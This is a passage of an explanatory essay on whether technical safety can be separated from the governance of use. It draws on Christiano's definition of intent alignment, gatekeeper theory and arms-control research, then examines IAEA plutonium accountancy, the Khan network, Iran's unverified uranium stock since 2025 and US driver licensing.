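# When technical safety can be separated from the governance of use: nuclear material, cars, encryption and AI

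## What it means to separate safety from use

A technology can do harm by failing, as when a lift cable snaps, or by working exactly as its makers intended when used by someone who means harm. Technical safety means making a technology behave as intended, without accidents, whoever uses it. Use governance means deciding who may use it and for what purposes, and enforcing those decisions.

Technical safety is separate from the governance of use when different institutions handle the two and each can do its part without redoing the other's. The people who make a technology safe can then leave others to decide what people do with it. Lifts work this way. An inspector checks the cables and brakes without needing to know the tenants, and the building's owner decides whose key card opens which floor without needing to understand brakes.

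The separation can fail in two ways. The building's owner might be able to keep intruders off the top floor only by ordering a different kind of lift, in which case the engineers would again be deciding who goes where. Or the manufacturer might be the only one able to turn a passenger away, which would put it in charge of the building's security. Governments have tried some version of this separation with nuclear material, motor vehicles and encryption, with uneven success.

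### What alignment leaves out

In artificial intelligence, whether safety can be separated from use depends on what "alignment" means. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant might misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, but would still count as aligned because the definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment".

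Christiano defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and separates this from working out which thing is right. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but likes it less because it brings in many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. His definition is even narrower than technical safety, since a well-meaning but incompetent AI would count as aligned and could still cause accidents.

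The post does not discuss malicious operators, but its definition allows H to be anybody. An AI aligned with a fraudster is trying to do what the fraudster wants. Researchers who solved alignment in this sense would still leave open who H may be and what H may ask for. Whether they can reasonably do so depends on whether some other institution can answer those questions.

The separation is also less clean than it looks. Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise", and he treats clarifying what "what H wants" means as part of the alignment problem. An AI that means well might give people new powers faster than their judgement can keep up, or persuade them with wrong arguments, and so change what they want while serving it. Somebody has to decide which influences on a user are acceptable, and that looks like a decision about use that arises within the technical work. Christiano's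 partial answer is that an aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when it clarifies H's preferences, weighing how much a decision matters to H against how annoying the question would be. This addresses H's own confusion but does not protect third parties to whom H is indifferent.

### Chokepoints, and the people who hold them

A chokepoint is something that every user needs, that few parties control, and that is hard to copy or replace. The only bridge to an island is an example. Everyone who drives there has to cross it, one authority runs it, and nobody can quickly build a second one. The authority can turn back a lorry without knowing how to build one. Chokepoints matter to separation because they let outsiders govern use without changing the design.

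Whoever holds the chokepoint also needs a reason to use it. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but could prevent it. One form, which he called gatekeeper liability, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false books. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, points out that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct and may have resources, information or authority that the state lacks, so rules aimed at them can work better than rules aimed at the culprits.

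Kraakman did not think that the law should conscript gatekeepers everywhere. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it of their own accord.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
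4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

To these Kraakman added the cost to innocent third parties, since a duty to police can sour a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

The third condition is close to the definition of a chokepoint. If a crooked client can easily find a more obliging accountant, the honest one's refusal achieves little. A gatekeeper with a perfect chokepoint can still fail the fourth condition. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who refuse to deal with people who are bad along some simple dimension, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long and close relationship. Lawyers and accountants can act as chaperones because they know their clients' affairs. Zittrain considers what the chaperone's role would have required of the companies that ran online message boards in the 1990s if the law had expected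 them to screen out defamation. They would have had to read everything their members posted and be able to judge whether it was true. Removing a message after the injured party complains is a bouncer's job and much less onerous. Similarly, the bridge authority can easily weigh a lorry, but it would have to act as a chaperone to find out what the driver means to do on the island.

Chokepoints can also disappear. Zittrain describes how later file-sharing networks often had no central website or service that anyone could shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but by his account the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. He expected aggrieved parties to turn next to software authors and ask for programs that someone could recall or modify after a user had put them to an undesirable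 purpose. This is the breakdown described above, in which outsiders lose their point of control and the pressure to govern use shifts to the makers.

### Generality

Generality depends on how many different uses one unmodified thing serves and how hard it is to tell the permitted uses from the forbidden ones. People can use the same pencil to write shopping lists, exam answers or ransom notes. Its manufacturer can keep toxic paint off it but cannot stop people from writing ransom notes with it.

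Cory Doctorow's 2011 lecture *The Coming War on General Computation* gives a well-known account of why ordinary regulation fails for general-purpose technologies. Doctorow observes that bank robbers escape on wheels, yet no legislature would respond by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for honest drivers but not for robbers. If a legislator had proof that hands-free car phones made driving dangerous, however, banning them would make sense, and a car without one would still be a car. He draws from this a rule of thumb that he thinks serves lawmakers well most of the time: special-purpose technologies are complex, and a feature can be removed from them without wrecking the rest.

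He argues that it is a mistake to apply the rule to computers, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that anyone can write for it, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those somebody dislikes. Asking for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds as modest as asking for a car without a phone only if a spreadsheet program is seen as a feature of the computer. He says that what manufacturers sell as an "appliance" is a complete computer with extra software that stops the owner from running other programs. He cites Sony, which put such software on six million audio CDs. The software terminated programs that tried to read the sound files and hid itself from the user.

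Doctorow's argument is strongest on the burden of enforcement. It shows that a restriction on a general-purpose machine has to work against the machine's owner indefinitely, and that whoever imposes it must keep some control over the device after the sale. It does not show that owners will always object. Five years earlier, Zittrain saw consumers choosing to move from open personal computers towards platforms that are easier to regulate. The argument also assumes that the user has the machine. If someone else keeps it, that owner can refuse a request without installing anything on the user's device.

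### When rival states try to agree

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe turned a related idea into a theory and tested it on arms control. They study dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. They observe that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so they look at two other properties to explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others.

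Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how far its military and civilian development follow the same path, how it is deployed, and how fast a state could convert one use into the other. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs before its parties can trust it.

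Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It determines how much monitoring reveals beyond the subject of the treaty. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other warships and merchant vessels. If a technology is separate from other military and civilian activity, an inspection reveals little else.

Inspection is therefore more necessary when a technology is hard to distinguish, but high integration increases its drawbacks. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the "dead zone".

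To test this, they listed all 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era and checked the list against the text of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time, which gave 29 cases. They graded each case as high or low on both properties, then examined agreements, failed negotiations and government records to see whether problems of detection and disclosure had shaped the outcome.

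| | Few, narrow uses | Many uses across the military or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Fewest obstacles to agreement (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspection is risky, but states need less of it (16 cases, including warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspection and can often bear it (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | Dead zone (5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970) |

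In the dead zone they found one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between cells, because the same two rivals negotiated over the same kind of object. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger and visibly different. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreement. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Early ones did few things, and their purposes were fairly easy to identify. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair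 it could also sabotage it, and both businesses and armies had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information revealed by inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides the outcome, and politics also changed in the same years. They did the grading themselves, on small groups of cases. Three of the six technologies in the same cell as nuclear technology produced no agreement, so a narrow range of uses seems to make a treaty possible without making it likely.

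Vaynman and Volpe's theory also covers only part of use governance. It concerns rival states that fear each other's inspectors, and a government policing its own citizens has much less reason to fear inspection. Motor vehicles fall in the dead zone, yet governments still license drivers. The study leaves out support technologies such as cryptologic equipment and components such as microprocessors, so it has no direct finding on encryption or chips. For dead-zone technologies, which they expect to include AI, they suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capabilities. They acknowledge the drawback that a state can then respond only after the damage has happened.

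### Five questions for any technology

Chokepoints and generality together suggest five questions about whether an outside body could govern the use of a given technology.

1. What must a user obtain? It may be a material, a machine, a permit, a file or an account with a supplier. If users need nothing in particular, outsiders have nothing to withhold.
2. Who controls it? Kraakman's third condition applies here. The controllers must be few enough that a user whom one of them refuses cannot simply go to the next, and they must be willing to refuse.
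3. Can it be copied? A controlled object that anyone can duplicate stops being a chokepoint after the first leak, however few people held it before.
4. Can forbidden uses be told from permitted ones? Sometimes the object itself gives the answer. In other cases an observer has to watch what the user does, at some cost in privacy or secrets.
5. Who governs use, and is that body separate from the makers? Laidlaw notes that private gatekeepers are not agents of the state with a duty to serve the public interest, and that the usual norms of public service do not bind them. A manufacturer that is the only party able to refuse a customer may refuse wisely, but it is then governing use itself.

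## Fissile material and nuclear safeguards

Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium, or uranium rich in the isotope U-235. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, write that who can make nuclear weapons depends on who has mastered the explosive chain reaction, and they count having enough fissile material as part of that mastery.

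Uranium ore is widespread, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235. Almost all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 4% U-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract it.

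Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted only about 25 such plants in operation worldwide, including those that turn plutonium into fresh reactor fuel. Fissile material also cannot be copied. A state that gives away 8 kg of plutonium has 8 kg less, and the recipient cannot turn it into 16. Fissile material is therefore close to an ideal chokepoint, but it is much harder to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a canister of plutonium looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it.

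### Dangerous and safe activities in 1946

In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, asked a board of consultants under David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed sorting activities by what they made physically possible. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended. It was dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle alterations, would help to provide raw materials, produce useful amounts of plutonium or U-235, or make the weapon itself.

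By this test the dangerous activities included mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and separating plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were clearly safe. The consultants also put some large power reactors in the safe group, but called this case "more marginal". An international authority would have a monopoly over the dangerous work, and nations, companies and universities could do the rest freely.

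Under this early plan for separation, nobody would need to ask what a hospital meant to do with its tracers. The consultants considered leaving the dangerous plants under national control with international inspection, but rejected this because they expected it to create suspicion and encourage deceit. They wrote that the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations or their citizens carried on dangerous activities.

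They also warned that the line would move. Power reactors seemed safe to them partly because U-235 or plutonium could be denatured, or mixed with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable as fuel. The current rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply this idea to uranium but not to plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies uranium below 20% U-235 as "indirect use" material, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, and plutonium as "direct use" material unless at least 80% of it is the isotope Pu-238.

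In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a revised version of the American proposal to the United Nations. He had added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have given up its lead by stages as the control system came into operation, but the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control began. The Soviet government was working on its own bomb and had little reason to accept an American monopoly in the meantime, or foreign control over its uranium industry. Both governments knew that fissile material was a chokepoint, but they could not agree on who should hold it. The plan failed in the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949.

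### Safety regulators and safeguards inspectors

The eventual system was close to the one the consultants had rejected. States own and run their nuclear plants, and international inspectors check the material. Reactor safety developed separately, under national regulators.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought these jobs conflicted, and Congress broke the commission up in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. This reform separated safety from promotion more than from the governance of use, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses exports and requires plants to guard and account for their nuclear material. But an engineer can review a reactor's cooling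 system without judging whether a foreign government is seeking nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, administers nuclear safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 aimed to prevent any more countries from joining the five nuclear powers of the time (Muller, 1990, *Prospects for the fourth review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). It came into force in 1970 and had 141 parties by 1990. Article III requires the parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The terms follow a model agreement, document INFCIRC/153.

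INFCIRC/153 calls for inspections that avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear activities and protect commercial secrets, as quoted in slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). It defines the inspectors' task as the timely detection of material diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors only have to establish that plutonium is missing, not what it was for or who took it. This matters for separating technical safety from the governance of use, because inspectors can measure how much material is present, but nobody can tell its intended use by looking at a canister.

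The division is imperfect because the IAEA's statute also requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Congress removed a similar conflict from the American system in 1974. Nuclear Policy 101 blames the IAEA's conflict for low expectations of inspection.

Inspectors also depend on the design of the plant, which determines where they can measure the material, so a state has to send the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Some engineers want to go further and build measurement into plants from the start, an approach called "safeguards by design". Kuperman and colleagues report that firms and governments have resisted giving the IAEA that much access for fear of losing trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil put large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings before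 inspectors arrived. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year.

### How inspectors count plutonium

The basic method is material accountancy, which works like an audit:

1. The plant's operator measures how much material is present at the start of a period, usually a year.
2. The operator adds what the plant receives and subtracts what it ships. The result is the amount that ought to be there at the end.
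3. At the end of the period the operator cleans out the process equipment as far as possible and measures what is actually there.
4. The IAEA checks at least some of these figures independently, in case someone has falsified them.

Any shortfall against a plant's records is called "material unaccounted for". For example, a plant might begin the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg and ship 7,900 kg. Its records would then show 600 kg. If the operator finds only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for.

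Material unaccounted for does not prove theft. Plutonium powder sticks to equipment, some of it ends up in waste, and measurements are imprecise. But a thief can use the same explanations to account for stolen material, and the IAEA's glossary lists diversion into material unaccounted for among the ways to conceal a theft. Other ways are to borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present, or to replace real fuel assemblies with dummies.

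Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters and how quickly they must notice it. The IAEA measures losses in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material wasted in manufacture. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

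| Material | One significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Standard goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
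| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

A small plant can work to these figures, but measurement error makes them hard to meet at a large reprocessing plant. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The standard error in its annual accounts is then 80 kg, so the books will often be out by tens of kilograms even if nothing has been stolen.

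Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. To be 95% sure of crossing that threshold, the true loss has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above it. The smallest loss that they can reliably detect is therefore:

3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Stealing one would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

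Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller estimated 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for a plant on the scale of Rokkasho in Japan, which can reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. This is slightly lower than 263 kg because it implies about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. The 1% error was the IAEA's own standard for reprocessing plants, and it had not changed by 2001.

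The IAEA once used this formula to set a relaxed target that plants could meet. By 1991 the term no longer appeared in its published criteria. Lyman, a critic of plutonium fuel at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that some people saw its removal as a tightening of standards, but suggests it may have hidden an embarrassing weakness.

Lyman also describes two real cases from Japan. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that powder had stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it. Its measurements of this residue were uncertain by about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The IAEA wanted the boxes cut open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator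 announced in 1996 that it had brought the figure below 10 kg. At the nearby reprocessing plant, Japan disclosed a cumulative plutonium discrepancy of 206 kg in 2003 and revised it to 59 kg a few months later. Lyman does not show that anyone stole plutonium in either case, but the cases are evidence that inspectors could not tell within a month, or even a year, whether someone had.

### Shorter accounts, cameras and seals

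One reply is to close the books more often. If less material passes through between two measurements, a 1% error covers fewer kilograms. For the plant above, the same formula gives:

| Accounting period | Plutonium handled | Standard error | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (2.7 significant quantities) |
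| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg (0.6 of a significant quantity) |

Miller also found that weekly accounts could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is inside the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. This adds an error that the table doesn't include. A thief who took 150 grams a week would also stay far below the weekly threshold, so inspectors would have to look for a pattern over many weeks.

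The other reply is that inspectors do not rely on accountancy alone. They also put seals on tanks and cameras over spent-fuel pools, so a thief would have to avoid detection by these as well as by the accounts. Kuperman and colleagues accept that this helps, but say that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves and pumps. They regard such measures as a supplement to better accounts.

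Miller's arithmetic also applies mainly to plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid. Most nuclear sites are easier to inspect. At a power station, inspectors can largely count fuel assemblies as separate objects. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA met its quantity goal in 2000 at 88% of 276 facilities that held direct-use material.

Material accounts can also reveal safety failures, as they did at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain. A broken pipe there leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and several of the safety indicators were malfunctioning. The safeguards department found the first sign of trouble in March 2005, when the plutonium received did not match the plutonium measured. Detection took about eight months, even though the operator had claimed that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational.

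### Ways around the chokepoint

Accountancy can detect losses only from material that inspectors know about, and it did not cover the plutonium used in India's first nuclear test. India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India had not signed the NPT, and Canada had no inspectors at the reactor. When India set off a device in May 1974, it called the explosion peaceful. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for what they would sell.

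Iraq had signed the NPT and accepted inspections, but before the 1991 Gulf War it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. During that time, inspectors visited its declared sites and found the accounts in order. They were following their rules, which required them to check whether declared material had gone missing. They learned the scale of the secret programme only after Iraq lost the war.

In 1993 the IAEA began work on stronger safeguards, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, older safeguards aimed to show that nobody had diverted material at declared facilities, whereas the new ones aimed to help the IAEA find undeclared activities early. States that accept the protocol give the agency more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, so the IAEA's conclusions vary by country. Hiroshima for Peace,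 a Japanese disarmament project, reported that the agency could conclude for 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 60 others with a protocol, it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. For 45 without one, it could confirm only that their declared material was in peaceful use.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors' methods worked but gave nobody the power to make the country cooperate. North Korea let inspectors in during 1992, and their analysis of samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

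A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, and took centrifuge designs home with him. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. Unlike enriched uranium, centrifuge designs are easy to copy. Suppliers' task had shifted from controlling the material to controlling the machines that make it, and then to controlling the designs for those machines.

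In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the development of centrifuges in twenty countries and argued that even developing countries might now be able to make enough enriched uranium for weapons without much foreign help. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than the older gaseous diffusion plants because they are smaller and use far less electricity. Kemp thought that governments should rely less on withholding technology and put more effort into addressing the reasons states want a bomb.

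His argument weakens the claim that fissile material remains a reliable chokepoint, but it does not make export controls useless. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan's network and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. A state that builds its own centrifuges needs years, skilled engineers and a supply of uranium, and each gives other governments a chance to detect the programme. Export controls can lengthen that period even if they cannot prevent the state from succeeding.

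### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly the accounts can go out of date. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed several of them. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to a Persian translation of its latest report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

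The main worry is Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the estimate by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

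By 13 November 2026 those checks were well over a year overdue. The Business Times article *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) describes an IAEA report of that date, in which the agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", because the last figures are old and nobody outside Iran can check them. The IAEA has not found that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme.

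Other evidence only narrows the possibilities. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched material. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still in that area, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never entered. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

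The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had said in a joint statement that inspections could resume fully only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

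Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Vaynman and Volpe's point about what an inspection reveals applies here, because even a visit to count uranium shows an enemy where it is. A state that expects more bombing has a stronger reason than usual to hide the location. The bombing damaged Iran's plants and ended the daily inspections that had tracked what they produced.

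### Ten states instead of twenty-five

The small number of nuclear-armed states is the strongest evidence for the system. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. This record helps explain why people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have suggested a body like the IAEA for AI.

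The comparison is not straightforward. Kennedy was issuing a warning to win support for arms control, and a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. Four states had nuclear weapons when he spoke in 1963, and six more got them despite the treaties. Vermeer judges that the American Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear technology for civilian use from 1953, probably sped up proliferation but also created many of the institutions that now restrain it.

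Other things besides safeguards held states back. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. A government might fear that its programme would provoke an attack, like Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, or prompt its neighbours to start their own. Building a bomb is also expensive, and a state caught doing it risks sanctions and the loss of nuclear fuel and equipment from abroad.

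These explanations are partly compatible with a role for safeguards, because a government that fears its neighbour's programme can more easily forgo its own if inspectors regularly confirm that the neighbour has none. Still, Vermeer notes that dozens of nations can make or acquire nuclear weapons, and a shortage of material cannot explain restraint in a country that already has plenty. Japan, for example, can enrich uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, but it has signed the NPT, admits inspectors and has not built a bomb.

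## Motor vehicles, number plates and driving licences

Nuclear safeguards depend on a material that few plants can make, whereas cars are everywhere. The US Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 297.5 million registered vehicles and 239.8 million licensed drivers in the United States in 2024. No government could realistically control driving by controlling the supply of cars. Governments still decide who may drive and how, mostly without changing the design of the car.

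In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and no state may set a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and police the roads. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, describes the regulation of driver behaviour as a power reserved to the states. Congress influences it by giving grants to states that adopt measures such as staged licences for teenagers and by cutting funding to states that refuse some others.

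### The public road as a chokepoint

An owner can keep a car in a garage or drive it around a farm without troubling anyone, but most owners need public roads to get where they want to go. Governments run these roads, which nobody can copy. An officer there can see the car, trace its owner from the number plate and stop the driver.

The legal basis for this in the United States is more than a century old. In July 1910 John Hendrick drove from his office in Washington into Maryland, where a law less than four weeks old required owners to register their cars and display a numbered plate. Drivers also needed a two-dollar licence, which the state could revoke. Hendrick had not registered his car, and a justice of the peace fined him $15. He argued that Maryland was unlawfully regulating interstate travel.

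The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915). It held that where Congress had not legislated, a state could require registration and drivers' licences for all motor vehicles on its roads, including those from other states. The justices pointed to the "constant and serious dangers to the public" from motor vehicles, and to the cost of the roads that Maryland had built for them. Hendrick's own offence concerned only registration, but the court's reasoning also covered licences. In *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916), the court also let states make owners from elsewhere appoint a state official to receive legal papers for them, so that visiting drivers could not avoid a lawsuit by going home.

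Because each state issues its own licences, a driver banned in one might apply in another. NHTSA therefore keeps a National Driver Register, which the U.S. Department of Transportation says helps police take drivers with suspended licences or serious violations off the road. People can also hide or swap number plates. By 1918 Maryland law required owners to keep plates unobscured and reasonably clean, and prohibited them from displaying another vehicle's number, according to the Maryland State Archives' *The Annotated Code of the Public General Laws of Maryland, 1918*.

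Driving licences are a looser chokepoint than fissile material, because a car will start for someone without a licence, whereas a state cannot build a plutonium bomb without plutonium. The police cannot check every driver, so the system relies on people expecting that they might be stopped and caring about the penalty, which is a safe assumption for most people.

### One main purpose

Nearly everyone uses a car to get somewhere. This is why Doctorow could say that a car without a phone is still a car, and it makes safety fairly easy to specify. The federal brake standard, for example, requires a car with cold brakes to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Engineers can test that on a track without knowing where the driver will go, and a car used for burglary needs the same brakes as any other.

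Most misuse can also be seen in how someone drives. An officer can measure speed with a radar gun, use a breath test to check whether a driver has drunk too much, and find out at the roadside whether a driver has a licence, all without knowing the purpose of the journey. These offences account for much of the harm. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports, from NHTSA's figures, that 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024, including 11,904 in crashes that involved a drunk driver and 11,288 in crashes that involved speeding. Some deaths belong to both groups. Officers find it much harder to spot a tired or distracted driver.

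Regulators have sometimes tried to build enforcement into the car. Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this, and in October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring such systems. But in 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a standard for technology that would prevent drunk people from driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline. Such a standard would make car designers responsible for part of what police officers now do, and it would affect sober drivers whenever the sensor made a mistake.

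### Do the rules work by themselves?

The clearest evidence comes from places that changed their rules while the cars stayed much the same. One such change is graduated licensing, in which a learner first drives under supervision, then alone but usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers, and later gets a full licence.

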